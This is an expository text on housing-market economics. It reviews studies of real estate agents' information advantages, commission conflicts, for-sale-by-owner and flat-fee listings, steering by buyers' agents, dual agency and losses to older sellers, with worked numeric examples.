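### Knowing when to leave a neighborhood

Kurlat and Stroebel (2014), in *Testing for Information Asymmetries in Real Estate Markets*, found signs that agents can also predict where prices will fall, which bargaining skill does not help anyone do. They used about 1.45 million sales in Los Angeles County from 1994 to 2011 and identified real estate professionals by matching names to licenses active at the time of sale.

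In an average quarter, professionals made up 4.3 percent of the sellers in a zip code. When their share was 2.7 percentage points higher, the homes sold there went on to appreciate about 0.13 percentage points less per year. The pattern remained after controlling for recent price growth, which was publicly visible. A higher share of professionals also coincided with falling incomes among mortgage applicants and more disadvantaged students in local schools, changes that buyers could not easily observe at the time. The price difference is small, but renovation by agents cannot explain it, because it appears in the prices of other people's homes.

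Homes that professionals bought gained about 0.74 percentage points more per year than similar homes with other buyers. Kurlat and Stroebel take this as evidence that agents pick better houses, but acknowledge that agents may also be better at reselling. Based on the Dallas estimates, an agent who bought for 1.2 percent less and sold for 2.1 percent more would gain about 0.73 points more per year over four and a half years, even without knowing anything about the neighborhood's future.

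Buyers who had bought or sold another home in the same zip code within the past year did even better, by 1.1 points a year. Local knowledge may be worth as much as a license, although people who buy and sell homes that often in one area may also be renovating them for profit.

### Having an advantage and withholding it

The Dallas study compares agents with individuals, and a gap between them can exist even if agents serve their clients loyally. The study therefore does not support the claim, made in The Real Estate Reality Show's notes for a 2017 podcast episode about it, that agents use their bargaining edge for themselves "but not for clients".

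Suppose that an agent's skill lowers the price of a home by a percent when the agent buys it. Of the other buyers, a fraction p hire an agent, and those agents pass on a fraction k of the benefit. The measured discount is then

D = a × (1 − p × k)

In Singapore, where buyers do not have to hire an agent, the observed discount, D, is 2.54 percent. The formula gives this discount if agents' skill is worth 2.54 percent and they pass on none of that value to clients. It also gives this discount if their skill is worth 5.08 percent, half of the other buyers hire an agent, and those agents pass on all of the value. The discount alone therefore cannot show whether agents pass on all of the value of their skill or none of it.

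In Dallas every sale in the data involved a broker, so the individuals had more professional help, and any remaining gap is somewhat better evidence of withholding. But agents cannot pass on some of their advantage to clients. An agent buying an investment can take whichever house is cheap that month, and even excellent advice won't give that flexibility to a family that needs three bedrooms near a particular school by September.

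The commission gives buyers' agents a reason to bargain less hard for clients. An agent who earns 1.5 cents on each extra dollar of the price loses $150 by getting a client's price down by $10,000, but saves nearly the whole $10,000 by doing the same on their own purchase. This incentive doesn't show how far agents act on it. In Singapore, agents bought their own homes at a discount, but Agarwal and colleagues found no premium when agents sold their own homes. Either agents there used their selling skill equally well for clients, or the skill that helped them buy was little use in selling.

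Lopez found that relatives of license holders get about the same premium as license holders themselves. A sharper test would separate relatives who hired the license holder in the family from those who hired an agent outside it. If only the first group got the premium, agents would seem to be doing something for family that they do not do for ordinary clients.

Even that would not show that the commission is the reason, since people work harder for family under any contract. Testing the commission's effect would require the same agents to serve similar clients under different contracts. Researchers could randomly assign buyers to contracts that pay the agent either the usual percentage or a fee that rises as the price falls below an independent appraisal. If clients with the second contract paid about what agents pay for their own homes, the percentage commission would explain the gap. If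 they still paid more, the cause would be what clients know, need or are willing to wait for. Judging by how widely prices in Dallas vary around the model's predictions, the experiment would need roughly 4,000 purchases under each contract to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.2 percent difference in price.

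## Sales without a full-service agent

Some owners sell without a listing agent, and others pay a flat-fee broker to put the home on the MLS and do the rest themselves. Their sales help answer whether an owner should hire a full-service agent, which sales of agents' own homes cannot settle. The agent-owned premium comes from comparing clients' sales with those of sellers who have an agent's knowledge and no conflict of interest. An owner who sells without an agent also avoids the conflict of interest but lacks the agent's knowledge.

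### The Realtors' comparison

The National Association of Realtors (NAR) surveys recent buyers and sellers every year. Its *2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2025) reports that only 5 percent of sales were by owner without an agent (for sale by owner, or FSBO), the lowest share on record, and that 91 percent of sellers used an agent. *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record* (Once, 2026) reports that the share of sellers using an agent rose to 92 percent in the 2026 survey.

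In the 2025 survey, the median FSBO home sold for $360,000 and the median agent-assisted home sold for $425,000, according to GAAR's *NAR 2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers*, a summary on the website of a local Realtors' association. The agent-assisted median is 18 percent higher. If agents caused all of that difference, the typical FSBO seller could pay an agent a 5 percent commission and still end up almost $44,000 better off.

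But the two medians describe different houses and sellers. According to GAAR, selling to a friend is among the most common reasons for going without an agent. A seller may deliberately charge a friend less, and doesn't need an agent to find a buyer. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) cites Realtors' figures from the early 2000s in which 44 percent of FSBO homes never went on the open market because the buyer and seller already knew each other. FSBO sellers also tended to be older and less wealthy than other sellers.

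The median home sold with an agent brought 37 percent more than the median FSBO home in the NAR's 2002 report, but only 16 percent more in its 2005 survey. Agents' effect on prices is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in three years, so something else probably explains at least part of the change.

Raw price comparisons gave opposite results in two places. On the Stanford University campus, homes sold through agents brought 43 percent more than FSBO homes. *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné, 2007) found that FSBO homes in Madison, Wisconsin, brought about 11 percent more than homes on the MLS. In both places, most of the gap disappeared once researchers accounted for differences in the houses and in when they sold.

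Early studies that controlled for such differences had conflicting results. Bernheim and Meer list two from the 1980s that found higher prices with an agent, and two, from 1982 and 1992, that found no effect. Some of the samples were tiny, including one of 134 sales, all in two condominium complexes.

### What hiring an agent changes

A full-service listing agent puts the home on the MLS, contributes knowledge and work, and brings a conflict of interest. The effect on the sale price is therefore

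E + K − C

where E is what exposure on the MLS adds, K is what the agent's knowledge and work add, and C is what the conflict of interest costs the client.

If the houses are comparable, the agent-owned premium estimates only C, the cost of the conflict. Suppose exposure adds 3 percent to the price, knowledge and work add 2 percent, and the conflict costs 4 percent. Agents' own homes would sell for 4 percent more than their clients' homes, but clients would get 1 percent more than if they had sold alone. Evidence of a conflict of interest therefore does not show that an owner should avoid agents.

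The studies below each compare a different pair of sellers, and so estimate different parts of the formula.

| Comparison | Both on the same listing service? | What the price gap estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own homes and clients' homes | Yes | C |
| Clients' homes and FSBO homes in Madison | No | E + K − C |
| Agents' own homes and FSBO homes in Madison | No | E + K |
| Clients' homes and FSBO homes at Stanford | Yes | K − C |
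| Clients' homes and flat-fee listings in three metropolitan areas | Yes | K − C |

Every estimate also includes selection, meaning any remaining difference between the houses or sellers in the two groups being compared. Owners choose how to sell, and those who expect to do well alone are the most likely to try.

### Two listing services in Madison

In 1998 Christie Miller and Mary Clare Murphy started a website, FSBOMadison.com, with ten listings. Nine came from newspaper advertisements and the tenth was Murphy's own house. Owners paid $75, and later $150, for a yard sign and a listing with a description, contact details and a few pictures. By 2004 about a quarter of Madison's listings began on the site.

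Hendel and colleagues combined the site's records with those of the local MLS and the city assessor. The combined data cover nearly every single-family home that owners put up for sale between 1998 and 2004, apart from new construction. Of 15,606 listings, 3,138 began on the FSBO site.

| Where the owner first listed | Sold there | Sold through the other service | Did not sell |
|---|---|---|---|
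| MLS | 86.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| FSBO site | 68.6% | 22.2% | 9.2% |

Almost all of the switching was from the FSBO site to the MLS. Hendel and colleagues explain this with a model in which a seller who lists a home first reaches all the buyers who are already looking, then has to wait for new ones. Buyers who know about the FSBO site also look at the MLS. An owner who fails to sell on the FSBO site can therefore still reach buyers who look only at the MLS, but an owner who fails to sell on the MLS will find no new buyers on the FSBO site.

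The model also predicts that patient sellers and owners of homes with wide appeal will try the FSBO site first, because they lose least from a failed attempt. These sellers would tend to get a good price wherever they listed, so FSBO homes could sell for more even if the site did nothing to raise the price.

Owners who started on the FSBO site took about 20 days longer to sell. Most of that delay came from those who switched to the MLS, who took 69 days longer than owners who listed and sold on the MLS. Those who sold on the FSBO site took only about one day longer, but that group includes only successful attempts, so its short delay does not show that the site found buyers as quickly as the MLS did. Among homes that eventually sold, those that started on the FSBO site were 12 percentage points less likely to sell within 90 days.

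### The price premium on the FSBO site

The table covers homes that sold where they were first listed. The second, third and fourth rows each add controls to the row above. The last row replaces the house and neighborhood controls with a fixed effect for each house and uses only homes that sold more than once.

| Controls in the regression | FSBO premium |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| Year and month | 4.0% |
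| House characteristics | 4.0% |
| Neighborhood | 3.2% |
| House fixed effect | 2.4% |

Timing accounts for most of the raw gap. The FSBO site was small in 1998, when houses were cheaper, and much larger by 2004. The houses' characteristics make almost no difference, and comparing sales of the same house lowers the premium only a little. Hendel and colleagues left out houses with major renovations, but fresh paint or new carpet could still have affected the comparison, as it may have in Phoenix.

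Owners who switched from the FSBO site to the MLS usually sold with an agent, but still got about 2.9 percent more than owners who had listed on the MLS from the start. Their premium was nearly as large as that of owners who sold on the FSBO site. Owners who chose to try selling alone therefore got a premium whether or not the attempt worked, which is a clue to where the premium comes from.

#### Agents' own homes as a benchmark

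To judge how much of the premium could come from skilled sellers, Hendel and colleagues compared FSBO owners with agents selling their own homes on the MLS. Both groups sell for themselves, so neither has a conflict of interest.

Agents' own homes in Madison sold for 2.1 percent more than comparable client-owned homes. The premium for homes sold by their owners (FSBO) was 1.1 percentage points larger, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.6 points.

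Hendel and colleagues assume that FSBO owners are no better at selling a home than professionals. If exposure on the MLS and an agent's knowledge raised prices noticeably, agents selling their own homes should have done better than FSBO owners, who had neither. The agents did slightly worse or about the same, so E + K in the formula was close to zero.

The assumption is reasonable for bargaining skill but weaker for patience, since an owner in no hurry might hold out longer than an agent. Agents may own better houses, but adjusting for that would make the FSBO owners' results look even better.

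The benchmark also provides evidence from Madison on whether agents hold out longer when selling their own homes. The agents' homes sold about one day faster than clients' homes, give or take eight days. As with the Texas houses, agents got the premium without a visible delay.

#### The same seller on both services

The third approach compares sales by the same person. Hendel and colleagues matched names to find 265 sellers who had used both services across 744 sales. Homes first listed on the FSBO site sold for 1.65 percent more in a model with a fixed effect for each seller, but the difference is not statistically significant.

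They conclude that the premium disappears once they account for the seller. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2.0 to 5.3 percent, so the result is about as consistent with the original 3 percent premium as with no premium. People who sell several houses in one city within seven years are also not typical homeowners, and some may be investors.

A larger comparison gives better evidence that the sellers differ. Among homes listed with an agent on the MLS from the start, those whose owners used the FSBO site for another sale sold for 0.9 percent more than the rest. Seller type would then account for a little under a third of the 3 percent premium, but the 0.9 percent estimate is only borderline statistically significant.

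It is also well below the 2.9 percent that switchers got. This may be because the switchers had chosen an asking price before any agent advised them, and then kept to it. They may also have been more patient than people who listed on the MLS straight away.

None of the three approaches produced evidence that listing on the MLS with an agent raised the price. Since a full commission was about 6 percent and the website charged $150, Hendel and colleagues conclude that FSBO owners were better off financially. They saved less when the buyer had an agent, because the buyer or seller usually agreed to pay that agent about 3 percent.

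Most owners still hired an agent. Some may not have known about the website, and others may have thought the full commission worth paying to avoid showing the house and handling the paperwork. The site's share of listings ranged from 8 to 44 percent across the neighborhoods that Hendel and colleagues report, and was highest near the university campus. Madison is a college town, and the data end before the housing bust, so owners in other cities or a weaker market might have had more trouble selling alone.

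The Madison comparison also changes two things at once, since the FSBO owners had neither an agent nor an MLS listing. If exposure on the MLS raised prices by 3 percent and agents' advice lowered them by 3 percent, the two effects would cancel out and the study would find no difference. Measuring the effect of the agent alone requires comparing sellers whose homes had the same exposure.

### The same free listing for everyone at Stanford

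Stanford University owns the land under roughly 800 campus homes and allows only faculty and some senior staff to buy them. The MLS doesn't help sellers in this market. Instead, the university's housing office sends every eligible buyer a monthly list of homes for sale, which owners can join for free with or without an agent. Owners who hire an agent pay the standard commission, historically 5 to 6 percent.

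Bernheim and Meer studied 755 sales from January 1980 to January 2008, 133 of which involved a listing agent. The 2012 revision of their paper gives these estimates of a listing agent's effect on the sale price.

| Controls in the regression | Effect of using an agent |
|---|---|
| Year of sale | +43% |
| House characteristics and neighborhood | +0.1% |
| House fixed effect | −5.9% |
| House fixed effect and separate price trends | −7.5% |
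| The same, and the seller's years in the home | −7.7% |

The drop from 43 percent to almost nothing shows how strongly agents' business was skewed toward large and expensive homes. Agents earn more from those listings, and Bernheim and Meer suggest that agents pursued them.

The house fixed effect compares changes in each house's price between sales. In an invented example, two campus houses each sell for $500,000 without an agent. Years later, the first sells again without an agent for $1,000,000, while the second sells through an agent for $940,000. The estimated effect of using an agent is then −6 percent. The campus suits this method because agents were rare there in the 1980s and handled about half of sales by the 2000s, so a number of houses switched from one kind of sale to the other.

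The comparison could be misleading if the two houses' values would have grown at different rates regardless of how they were sold. Bernheim and Meer estimated how likely each home was to sell through an agent, given its characteristics, and allowed for a separate price trend among the homes more likely to do so. Those homes had generally gained value faster than the others, so the estimated loss from using an agent rose from 5.9 to 7.5 percent.

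The evidence supports the negative sign of the estimates better than their size. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −12 to +1 percent for the first estimate and from about −14 to −0.5 percent for the second.

Agents' advice on the asking price may account for much of the loss. Across sales of the same house, the initial asking price was 6 percent lower when the owner used an agent, but with the most controls the difference was 4 percent and not statistically significant.

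The evidence on whether agents sell homes faster is mixed. In estimates without house fixed effects, a typical home had a 50 percent chance of selling within two months with an agent and 24 percent without one, but by the fifth month the chances of having sold were nearly equal. Agents who favor quick sales would produce this pattern. When Bernheim and Meer compared sales of the same home, the difference in time to sale was no longer significant.

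#### Who hired an agent

Owners in a hurry might both hire an agent and accept a low price. Bernheim and Meer could not use seller fixed effects because too few people had sold more than one campus home, so they looked at how sellers behaved as buyers. They found 125 purchases by people who also sold a campus home, 17 of whom had used an agent for their own sale. Those 17 do not look like weak bargainers, since they got discounts from the asking price about 2 percentage points larger than the rest did, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

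The check omits professors who leave for a job in another city, because they do not buy another campus home and so are not among the 125. These sellers have a deadline and may want someone else to handle the sale. If they often hired agents, part of the loss would come from their deadlines.

There were also few agents, and two of them handled 59 of the 133 sales. In a model without house fixed effects, homes sold by one agent brought about 9 percent more than those sold by the others. An average over so few agents may reflect those individuals more than agents elsewhere.

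#### How large a loss is plausible

Stanford's estimate of −5.9 percent is K − C in the formula. If the conflict of interest cost clients about 3.7 percent there, as estimated for Chicago, K would be about −2.2 percent, meaning that agents' knowledge and work themselves lowered the price. Either the conflict was worse at Stanford, or the estimate is too large, which is possible given its wide confidence interval.

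The theory of biased advice supports the same conclusion, since clients who understand the bias should not be worse off for hearing the advice. A quicker sale could justify a lower price, but the largest estimate of the time saved is 1.9 months. At the search example's holding cost of $500 a week on a $300,000 house, that time is worth about $4,100, or 1.4 percent of the price. A loss of 5.9 percent or more would mean that owners trusted their agents too much.

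Some owners may have hired agents because they expected a higher sale price. After an early version of the study reached campus homeowners in late 2006, the share of sellers who used an agent fell from 59.5 percent that year to 28.6 percent in 2007. If owners had mainly been paying for convenience, a report on prices should have mattered less to them.

Bernheim and Meer argue that the results are relevant elsewhere, because campus owners had no source of price information that owners in nearby towns lacked. But an agent in an ordinary town might earn the commission partly by reaching more buyers, and a campus agent cannot reach any that the circular doesn't. Professors may also be better than the average owner at using a list of recent sales to choose a price. Both differences would make agents look less useful at Stanford than they are for most clients.

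### Why the Stanford estimate changed

*How Much Value Do Real Estate Brokers Add?* (Bernheim and Meer 2008), the first published version of the study, had found no effect on price. The estimate from the model with a house fixed effect was −0.02 percent, with a confidence interval from about −6 to +6 percent. The clear benefit of using an agent was that homes sold about 42 percent faster.

Bernheim and Meer do not say why the estimate changed. Most of the change must come from the data, because the same type of model gave about zero in the first version and −5.9 percent in the revision. The new controls, separate price trends and the seller's years in the home, account only for the further step to −7.7 percent.

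The first version used 680 sales up to December 2005, including 95 with an agent. The revision added two years and had 40 percent more sales with an agent. Bernheim and Meer report that leaving out all sales after 2006 changed the results only slightly, so those sales are not the main cause of the difference between the two versions' results. The remaining possible causes are the sales from 2006 and any corrections to older records.

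Three differences between the versions suggest such corrections. The number of recorded campus sales fell from 1,122 to 1,064, although the later version covers a longer period. The average age of sellers rose from 48 to 58, partly because the researchers found the ages of many more sellers. In the model with house fixed effects, the gain in speed shrank from 42 percent to 6 percent, a large change given that the two samples mostly overlap.

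Without house fixed effects, the estimated effect on price was close to zero in both versions. Only the estimates that compare sales of the same home changed, and these depend on the 189 homes that sold more than once. With so few homes, a modest number of new or corrected sales can change the estimate by several percentage points. The safest conclusion from both versions is that agents at Stanford did not raise prices by enough to cover their commission, and may have lowered them.

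### Flat-fee listings

A flat-fee broker gives ordinary owners the same exposure as other sellers but without an agent's advice, as the circular did for Stanford owners. In Madison, one such broker charged $399 for six months on the MLS. Bernheim and Meer report that the fee elsewhere was generally between $200 and $900. The owner usually still offered to pay the buyer's agent.

For years there were too few MLS-only listings to study. As of 2007, eight states had "minimum service" laws that stopped brokers from selling an MLS listing on its own, and some MLSs had their own rules against it. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission challenged these restrictions, arguing that they forced owners to buy services they did not want.

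Cunningham, Gerardi and Shen (2022), in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper revised in 2024, used listings and sales from three large metropolitan areas over more than 20 years. Homes sold through flat-fee brokers brought 1 to 4 percent more than the average sale with a full-service agent. These prices are before commission, so the saving on the listing agent's fee is additional.

This comparison also estimates K − C, at between −1 and −4 percent. The agent-owned premiums reported for most markets, which estimate C, are mostly between about 2 and 5 percent. The two sets of figures are consistent if the average agent's knowledge and work add little to the price beyond what owners can achieve themselves once the home is on the MLS.

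Selection could produce some of the same gap. An owner who chooses a flat-fee broker has probably thought about the commission, and may have sold homes before or own one that is easy to sell. Some of the models in the study include a fixed effect for each property, which controls for the lasting appeal of the house but not for differences between sellers. In Madison, people who sometimes sold alone got 0.9 percent more even when they used an agent. That difference would account for nearly all of a 1 percent premium but less than a quarter of a 4 percent one.

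As in Chicago, the price comparison leaves out homes that never sold. An owner with nobody to advise on the price may be more likely to ask too much and give up. An owner who offered buyers' agents a low commission could also lose out if those agents steered their clients to other homes.

Agents' results vary widely around these averages. Cunningham and colleagues found a small group of agents who got much better results than the rest and kept doing so, which luck would not explain. Their advantage was greater in slow markets than in booming ones, where almost anyone can sell a house. In a slow market, then, which agent an owner hires may matter more than whether they hire one.

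### What the owner ends up with

The median existing home sold for $429,300 in May 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2026). The following example rounds this to $430,000 and uses the delays and success rates from Madison. It assumes the home sells for the same price whichever way the owner sells it, each side's agent gets 2.5 percent, and the owner pays the buyer's agent. Each extra day costs the owner $100, which is the same share of the home's value as the $500 a week in the search example.

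| Route | Commissions and fees | Cost of extra time | Owner's net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-service agent from the start | $21,500 | $0 | $408,500 |
| FSBO site, attempt succeeds | $10,900 | $100 | $419,000 |
| FSBO site, attempt fails, then full-service agent | $21,650 | $6,900 | $401,450 |
| FSBO site first, average of the two outcomes | $13,500 | $1,800 | $414,700 |
| Flat-fee broker, attempt succeeds | $11,150 | $0 | $418,850 |

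A successful for-sale-by-owner (FSBO) sale leaves the owner $10,500 ahead of a client with a full-service agent. A failed attempt costs the owner $7,050, because the sale takes another 69 days and the owner still pays the full commission. Of the Madison owners who started on the FSBO site and eventually sold, 75.5 percent sold there and 24.5 percent switched to a full-service agent. Given those rates, trying the FSBO site first gains an owner about $6,200 on average.

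That sum has to pay for the owner's work. Someone who spent 60 hours on calls, showings and paperwork would earn about $100 an hour. If the buyer had no agent, an owner who sold the home would keep another $10,750.

Trying to sell without an agent first pays on average if the chance of success is above 40 percent. In Madison the success rate ranged from 31 to 100 percent across most neighborhoods, so in a few of them an owner would have done better to hire an agent from the start. At Madison's overall success rate, waiting would have to cost about $450 a day to cancel out the average gain. An owner who had already bought the next house and was paying for both might face a cost that high.

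Some homes never sell. Their owners owe no commission but still wait for months. The example leaves out these homes, but the omission does not favor the FSBO route. In Madison, 9 percent of the listings that began on the FSBO site ended without a sale, compared with 14 percent on the MLS.

A price 1 percent higher would raise the owner's proceeds from a flat-fee listing to about $423,000, and a price 4 percent higher would raise them to about $435,600. If recovering from a failed flat-fee attempt took as long as it did on Madison's FSBO site, an owner who expected the same price either way would need at least a 41 percent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

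The assumption about price matters most. If the buyer's agent is paid in every case, then to cover the listing side's commission, a full-service agent has to sell the home for about 2.6 percent more than the owner could. After allowing for failed attempts and delay, trying the FSBO site first has no average advantage if it lowers the price by 1.5 percent. The Madison comparison of the same sellers on both services gives an interval from 2 percent less to 5 percent more on the FSBO site, which only just includes a 1.5 percent loss.

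## What happens when agents are paid differently

If listing agents settle too soon because they keep only 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, agents who keep more should hold out longer. At firms such as RE/MAX, agents pay the firm a fixed fee and keep the whole listing commission, so they keep about 3 cents of each extra dollar.

### Agents who keep the whole commission

In the search example, raising the share from 1.5 to 3 cents raised the average sale price by 1.6 percent, from $303,700 to $308,500, and added half a week to the wait. Munneke and Yavas (2001), in *Incentives and Performance in Real Estate Brokerage*, compared full-commission agents with traditional ones and found no difference in price or selling time, as their theoretical model had predicted.

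One possible reason comes from Williams's model. An agent who keeps the whole commission on every house, rather than half, also gives up twice as much income from other houses for each hour spent on this one, so c/s need not change. A client who doubled the agent's share on a single listing might see a bigger change, because the agent's other work would still pay the same.

A small sample could also hide a real effect. The experiment on buyers' agents described earlier would need about 4,000 purchases under each contract to detect a price difference of 1.2 percent. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 1.6 percent would take about 2,250 sales by each kind of agent, so a comparison of a few hundred sales would usually miss it.

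Agents also choose how they are paid. Suppose one firm charges its agents $27,000 a year and lets them keep their full commissions, while a traditional firm takes $4,500 from each sale. An agent earns more under the fixed fee only by selling more than six houses a year. Zumpano, Johnson and Anderson (2009), in *Determinants of Real Estate Agent Compensation Choice*, found that agents with higher incomes and more tolerance for risk were more likely to choose to keep their full commissions, and concluded that better pay alone may not make agents work harder.

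If full-commission agents are more skilled, their clients should get higher prices even if the larger share has no effect, which makes the lack of a difference harder for the incentive theory to explain. But productive agents also tend to carry more listings, and houses sell more slowly and for less when the agent is busy. These two selection effects could cancel out.

Other evidence contradicts Munneke and Yavas. *Intra-firm Real Estate Brokerage Compensation Choices and Agent Performance* (2008) reports that full-payout agents sold houses faster and at higher prices. It describes these agents as "more skilled and productive", and skill would explain both results. The larger share alone should have slowed sales, since the agent gains more by waiting.

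Some agents keep much less than 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. According to a 2026 report described by HousingWire, referral companies, which send clients to agents, can take nearly half of the commission, and agents who work with them are often under pressure to sell quickly. An agent who gives up 40 percent of the commission keeps only 0.9 cents, which raises c/s from $13,333 to about $22,200. In the search example, that agent would recommend the first offer, whatever it was. Comparing the same agent's referred and unreferred clients would test this and avoid most of the selection problem in the RE/MAX studies.

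### Buyers' agents and the commission on offer

An agent's pay depends far more on which deal closes than on its price. Suppose a buyer's agent could show a client either of two $300,000 houses, one offering the buyer's side 2.5 percent and the other 2 percent. After the firm takes half, the agent earns $3,750 from the first and $3,000 from the second. A listing agent would have to raise a sale price by $50,000 to earn the same extra $750.

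Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, tested whether buyers' agents act on such differences, using 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered buyers' agents less than 2.5 percent were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer. Sale prices hardly differed. Since nine out of ten listings offered either 2 or 2.5 percent, these results mostly show the effect of half a percentage point in commission.

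Low-commission homes might be worse houses, so the researchers compared different listings of the same house. To check whether listing agents were neglecting homes that paid them less, they also paired homes that the same agent had listed in the same year, with listing commissions within $500 of each other but different commissions offered to the buyer's agent. The listing agent had the same reason to work on both, but the home that offered the buyer's agent less was less likely to sell.

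Patient sellers might choose cheap brokers and then wait for a high price, so Barwick and colleagues measured patience by dividing each asking price by the price predicted by a hedonic regression. Separately, they used a fixed effect for each seller. Low commission offers were still associated with worse outcomes. The association was stronger in neighborhoods where most other sellers offered more, which is consistent with steering, because an agent there could easily find a better-paying house to show.

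The 2015 working paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, includes a model of how this pushes commissions up. Two identical houses are for sale, but there is one buyer, whose agent decides which house to show. Each seller would rather keep the house than end up with less than v after costs. If houses sell at price p and the listing and buyer's sides get equal commissions, the sellers bid the commission for each side up to

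H = (p − v) / 2

If the sale price p is $300,000 and the house is worth v = $282,000 to the seller, the seller pays a 6 percent commission, with $9,000 going to each side. A seller who offered a lower commission would get no visit from the buyer. The commission takes the seller's whole gain from selling, even if showing the house costs the agent very little.

Real sellers are less constrained, but they do pay for speed. Barwick and colleagues estimate that those who offered high commissions paid $4,455 more on average and sold 20 days sooner. At the search example's holding cost of $500 a week, 20 days are worth about $1,430. Paying the other $3,000 or so would make sense only if the better chance of a sale were worth that much to sellers, or if they were in a great hurry.

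Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, looked for steering at an earlier stage, when agents forward listings to clients. They used nationwide data on how often people viewed individual listings on Redfin's website. Homes with low commissions got fewer views, even though buyers searching on their own had no reason to avoid low commissions, because until recently the MLS showed the commission to agents but not to buyers.

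Homes with the lowest commissions took 33 percent longer to sell nationwide. In a typical market, they were also 75 percent more likely not to sell at all. If 20 percent of ordinary listings failed to sell, 35 percent of the listings with the lowest commissions would fail. These effects are larger than those in Massachusetts partly because they are for the lowest commissions, but even homes with commissions slightly below the going rate did worse.

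Poor photographs could also explain why a house gets few views and sells slowly, and a low-fee broker might take poor photographs. The Massachusetts pairs help address this problem because both homes in each pair had the same listing agent. Fried, one of the three researchers, used to work for REX, a brokerage that competed on low fees and had an interest in showing that rivals steered clients away from low-commission listings.

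Realtors' groups deny that steering happens. They argue that agents have a legal duty to put clients first, and that buyers who noticed missing homes would switch agents. That competition presumably limits steering, since most low-commission homes do sell. But a buyer who never hears about a house is unlikely to know it was left out. The MLS no longer displays the commission, but Barry and colleagues note that buyers' agents can still generally find it out.

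### When one agent serves both sides

A listing agent who also represents the buyer collects both halves of the commission, so the agent would earn as much from selling a $300,000 house to their own buyer for $150,000 as from selling it to another agent's buyer for the full price. No client would knowingly accept $150,000, but a price cut of a few thousand dollars would cost the agent very little compared with the second half of the commission.

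Waller and Li (2026) found in *Determinants of dual agency transactions* that how the two sides split the commission is one factor behind deals within a single brokerage. The effect on prices is harder to measure, but Zillow estimates in *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) that sellers lost about $2,165 per sale in such deals from 2023 to 2025. These deals made up 4.7 percent of the sales it analyzed.

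To get this figure, Zillow took its automated estimate of each home's value three months before the sale and adjusted it for price changes in the zip code. It then divided the sale price by the adjusted estimate and compared the median ratios for sales with one agent and sales with two. An automated estimate can easily miss a leaking roof or an old kitchen. If owners of neglected houses are more likely to sell to their own agent's client, Zillow would attribute the lower prices caused by the houses' condition to sharing an agent.

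Zillow also estimated that sellers who kept their homes off the MLS got 1.3 percent less, typically about $4,230, and that sellers of cheaper homes got 2.2 percent less. Zillow runs the most visited real estate website in the United States and sells services to agents, so it has a commercial interest in discouraging private sales that keep homes off public sites. For *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion*, Garza (2026) asked a Chicago broker and a real estate economist who were not involved in the research to review the findings. According to the article, the housing market may be too complex for conclusions of this kind.

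Levitt and Syverson found almost no price difference on clients' homes when the buyer had no separate agent, though some of those buyers had no agent at all. A 2015 study by Johnson and others, cited in the Philadelphia Fed working paper discussed below, found that prices were 6.35 percent higher with a shared agent when the agent owned the home, and 5.14 percent lower when a bank owned it. The contrast fits the theory well, because an agent who owns the house has a strong incentive to press a buyer they also represent to pay more. The discount for government-owned homes was 25.1 percent, which is too large to plausibly result from an agent's divided loyalty alone and suggests that the homes' condition also matters.

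### Older sellers and private listings

Clients who are less able to question an agent should lose more. In *Aging and Housing Returns*, a 2025 Philadelphia Fed working paper, Amornsiripanitch, Strahan and Zhang matched property deeds to voter records to find sellers' ages in about 51 million transactions. The yearly rise in a home's value between purchase and sale was similar for sellers between 40 and 70, then fell steadily with age. An 80-year-old earned about 0.5 percentage points less per year than a 45-year-old, which lowers the sale price by more than 5 percent over an average ownership of 11 years.

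Poor upkeep and a lack of renovation explained about a quarter of the gap. Older sellers did not seem to be in more of a hurry, since their homes took as long to sell and agents did not describe them as "motivated" more often. But they were more likely to sell through an agent without using the MLS, and to sell to investors. Sellers over 75 earned 0.51 points less per year than sellers in their forties when they sold on the MLS to a non-investor, and about 1 point less when they sold privately to an investor.

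An older owner might prefer a private sale because it brings fewer strangers into the house. To separate this preference from the agent's influence, Amornsiripanitch and colleagues studied a rule change that made private listings more transparent in the MLS that serves Illinois. Private listings became less common there after the change, and the gap in returns for older sellers fell from 0.83 to 0.40 points a year. The gap had shown no sign of a trend before the change.

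Over 11 years, the improvement of 0.43 points a year adds up to almost 5 percent of the price. That is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst ways of selling in the national figures, even though many older owners in Illinois would have sold on the MLS anyway, so something else may have helped older sellers there at the same time. The rule did not change commissions. The result is evidence that agents' conduct in private sales was costing older clients money, and that openness can reduce the loss without a new pay contract.

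### Other contracts for the same house

The table uses the search example, with its weekly offers of $280,000 to $320,000, to show how different contracts would affect an ordinary client. Each week of waiting still costs the agent $200 and the client $500. "Pay" means what the listing agent personally receives. The table omits what the client owes the buyer's agent and the brokerage firm, on the assumption that this amount is the same under every contract.

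| Listing agent's pay | Lowest offer the agent accepts | Average sale price | Average wait | Agent's pay minus weekly costs | What the client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $4,500 at the sale | Any | $300,000 | 1.0 week | $4,300 | $295,000 |
| 1.5% of the price | $287,300 | $303,700 | 1.2 weeks | $4,310 | $298,500 |
| 3% of the price | $296,900 | $308,500 | 1.7 weeks | $8,910 | $298,300 |
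| $2,100 plus 20% above $300,000 | $311,100 | $315,500 | 4.5 weeks | $4,310 | $308,100 |
| $2,100 plus 20% above $280,000 | $311,100 | $315,500 | 4.5 weeks | $8,310 | $304,100 |
| $2,100 plus 20% above $315,000 | Any | $300,000 | 1.0 week | $1,960 | $297,300 |

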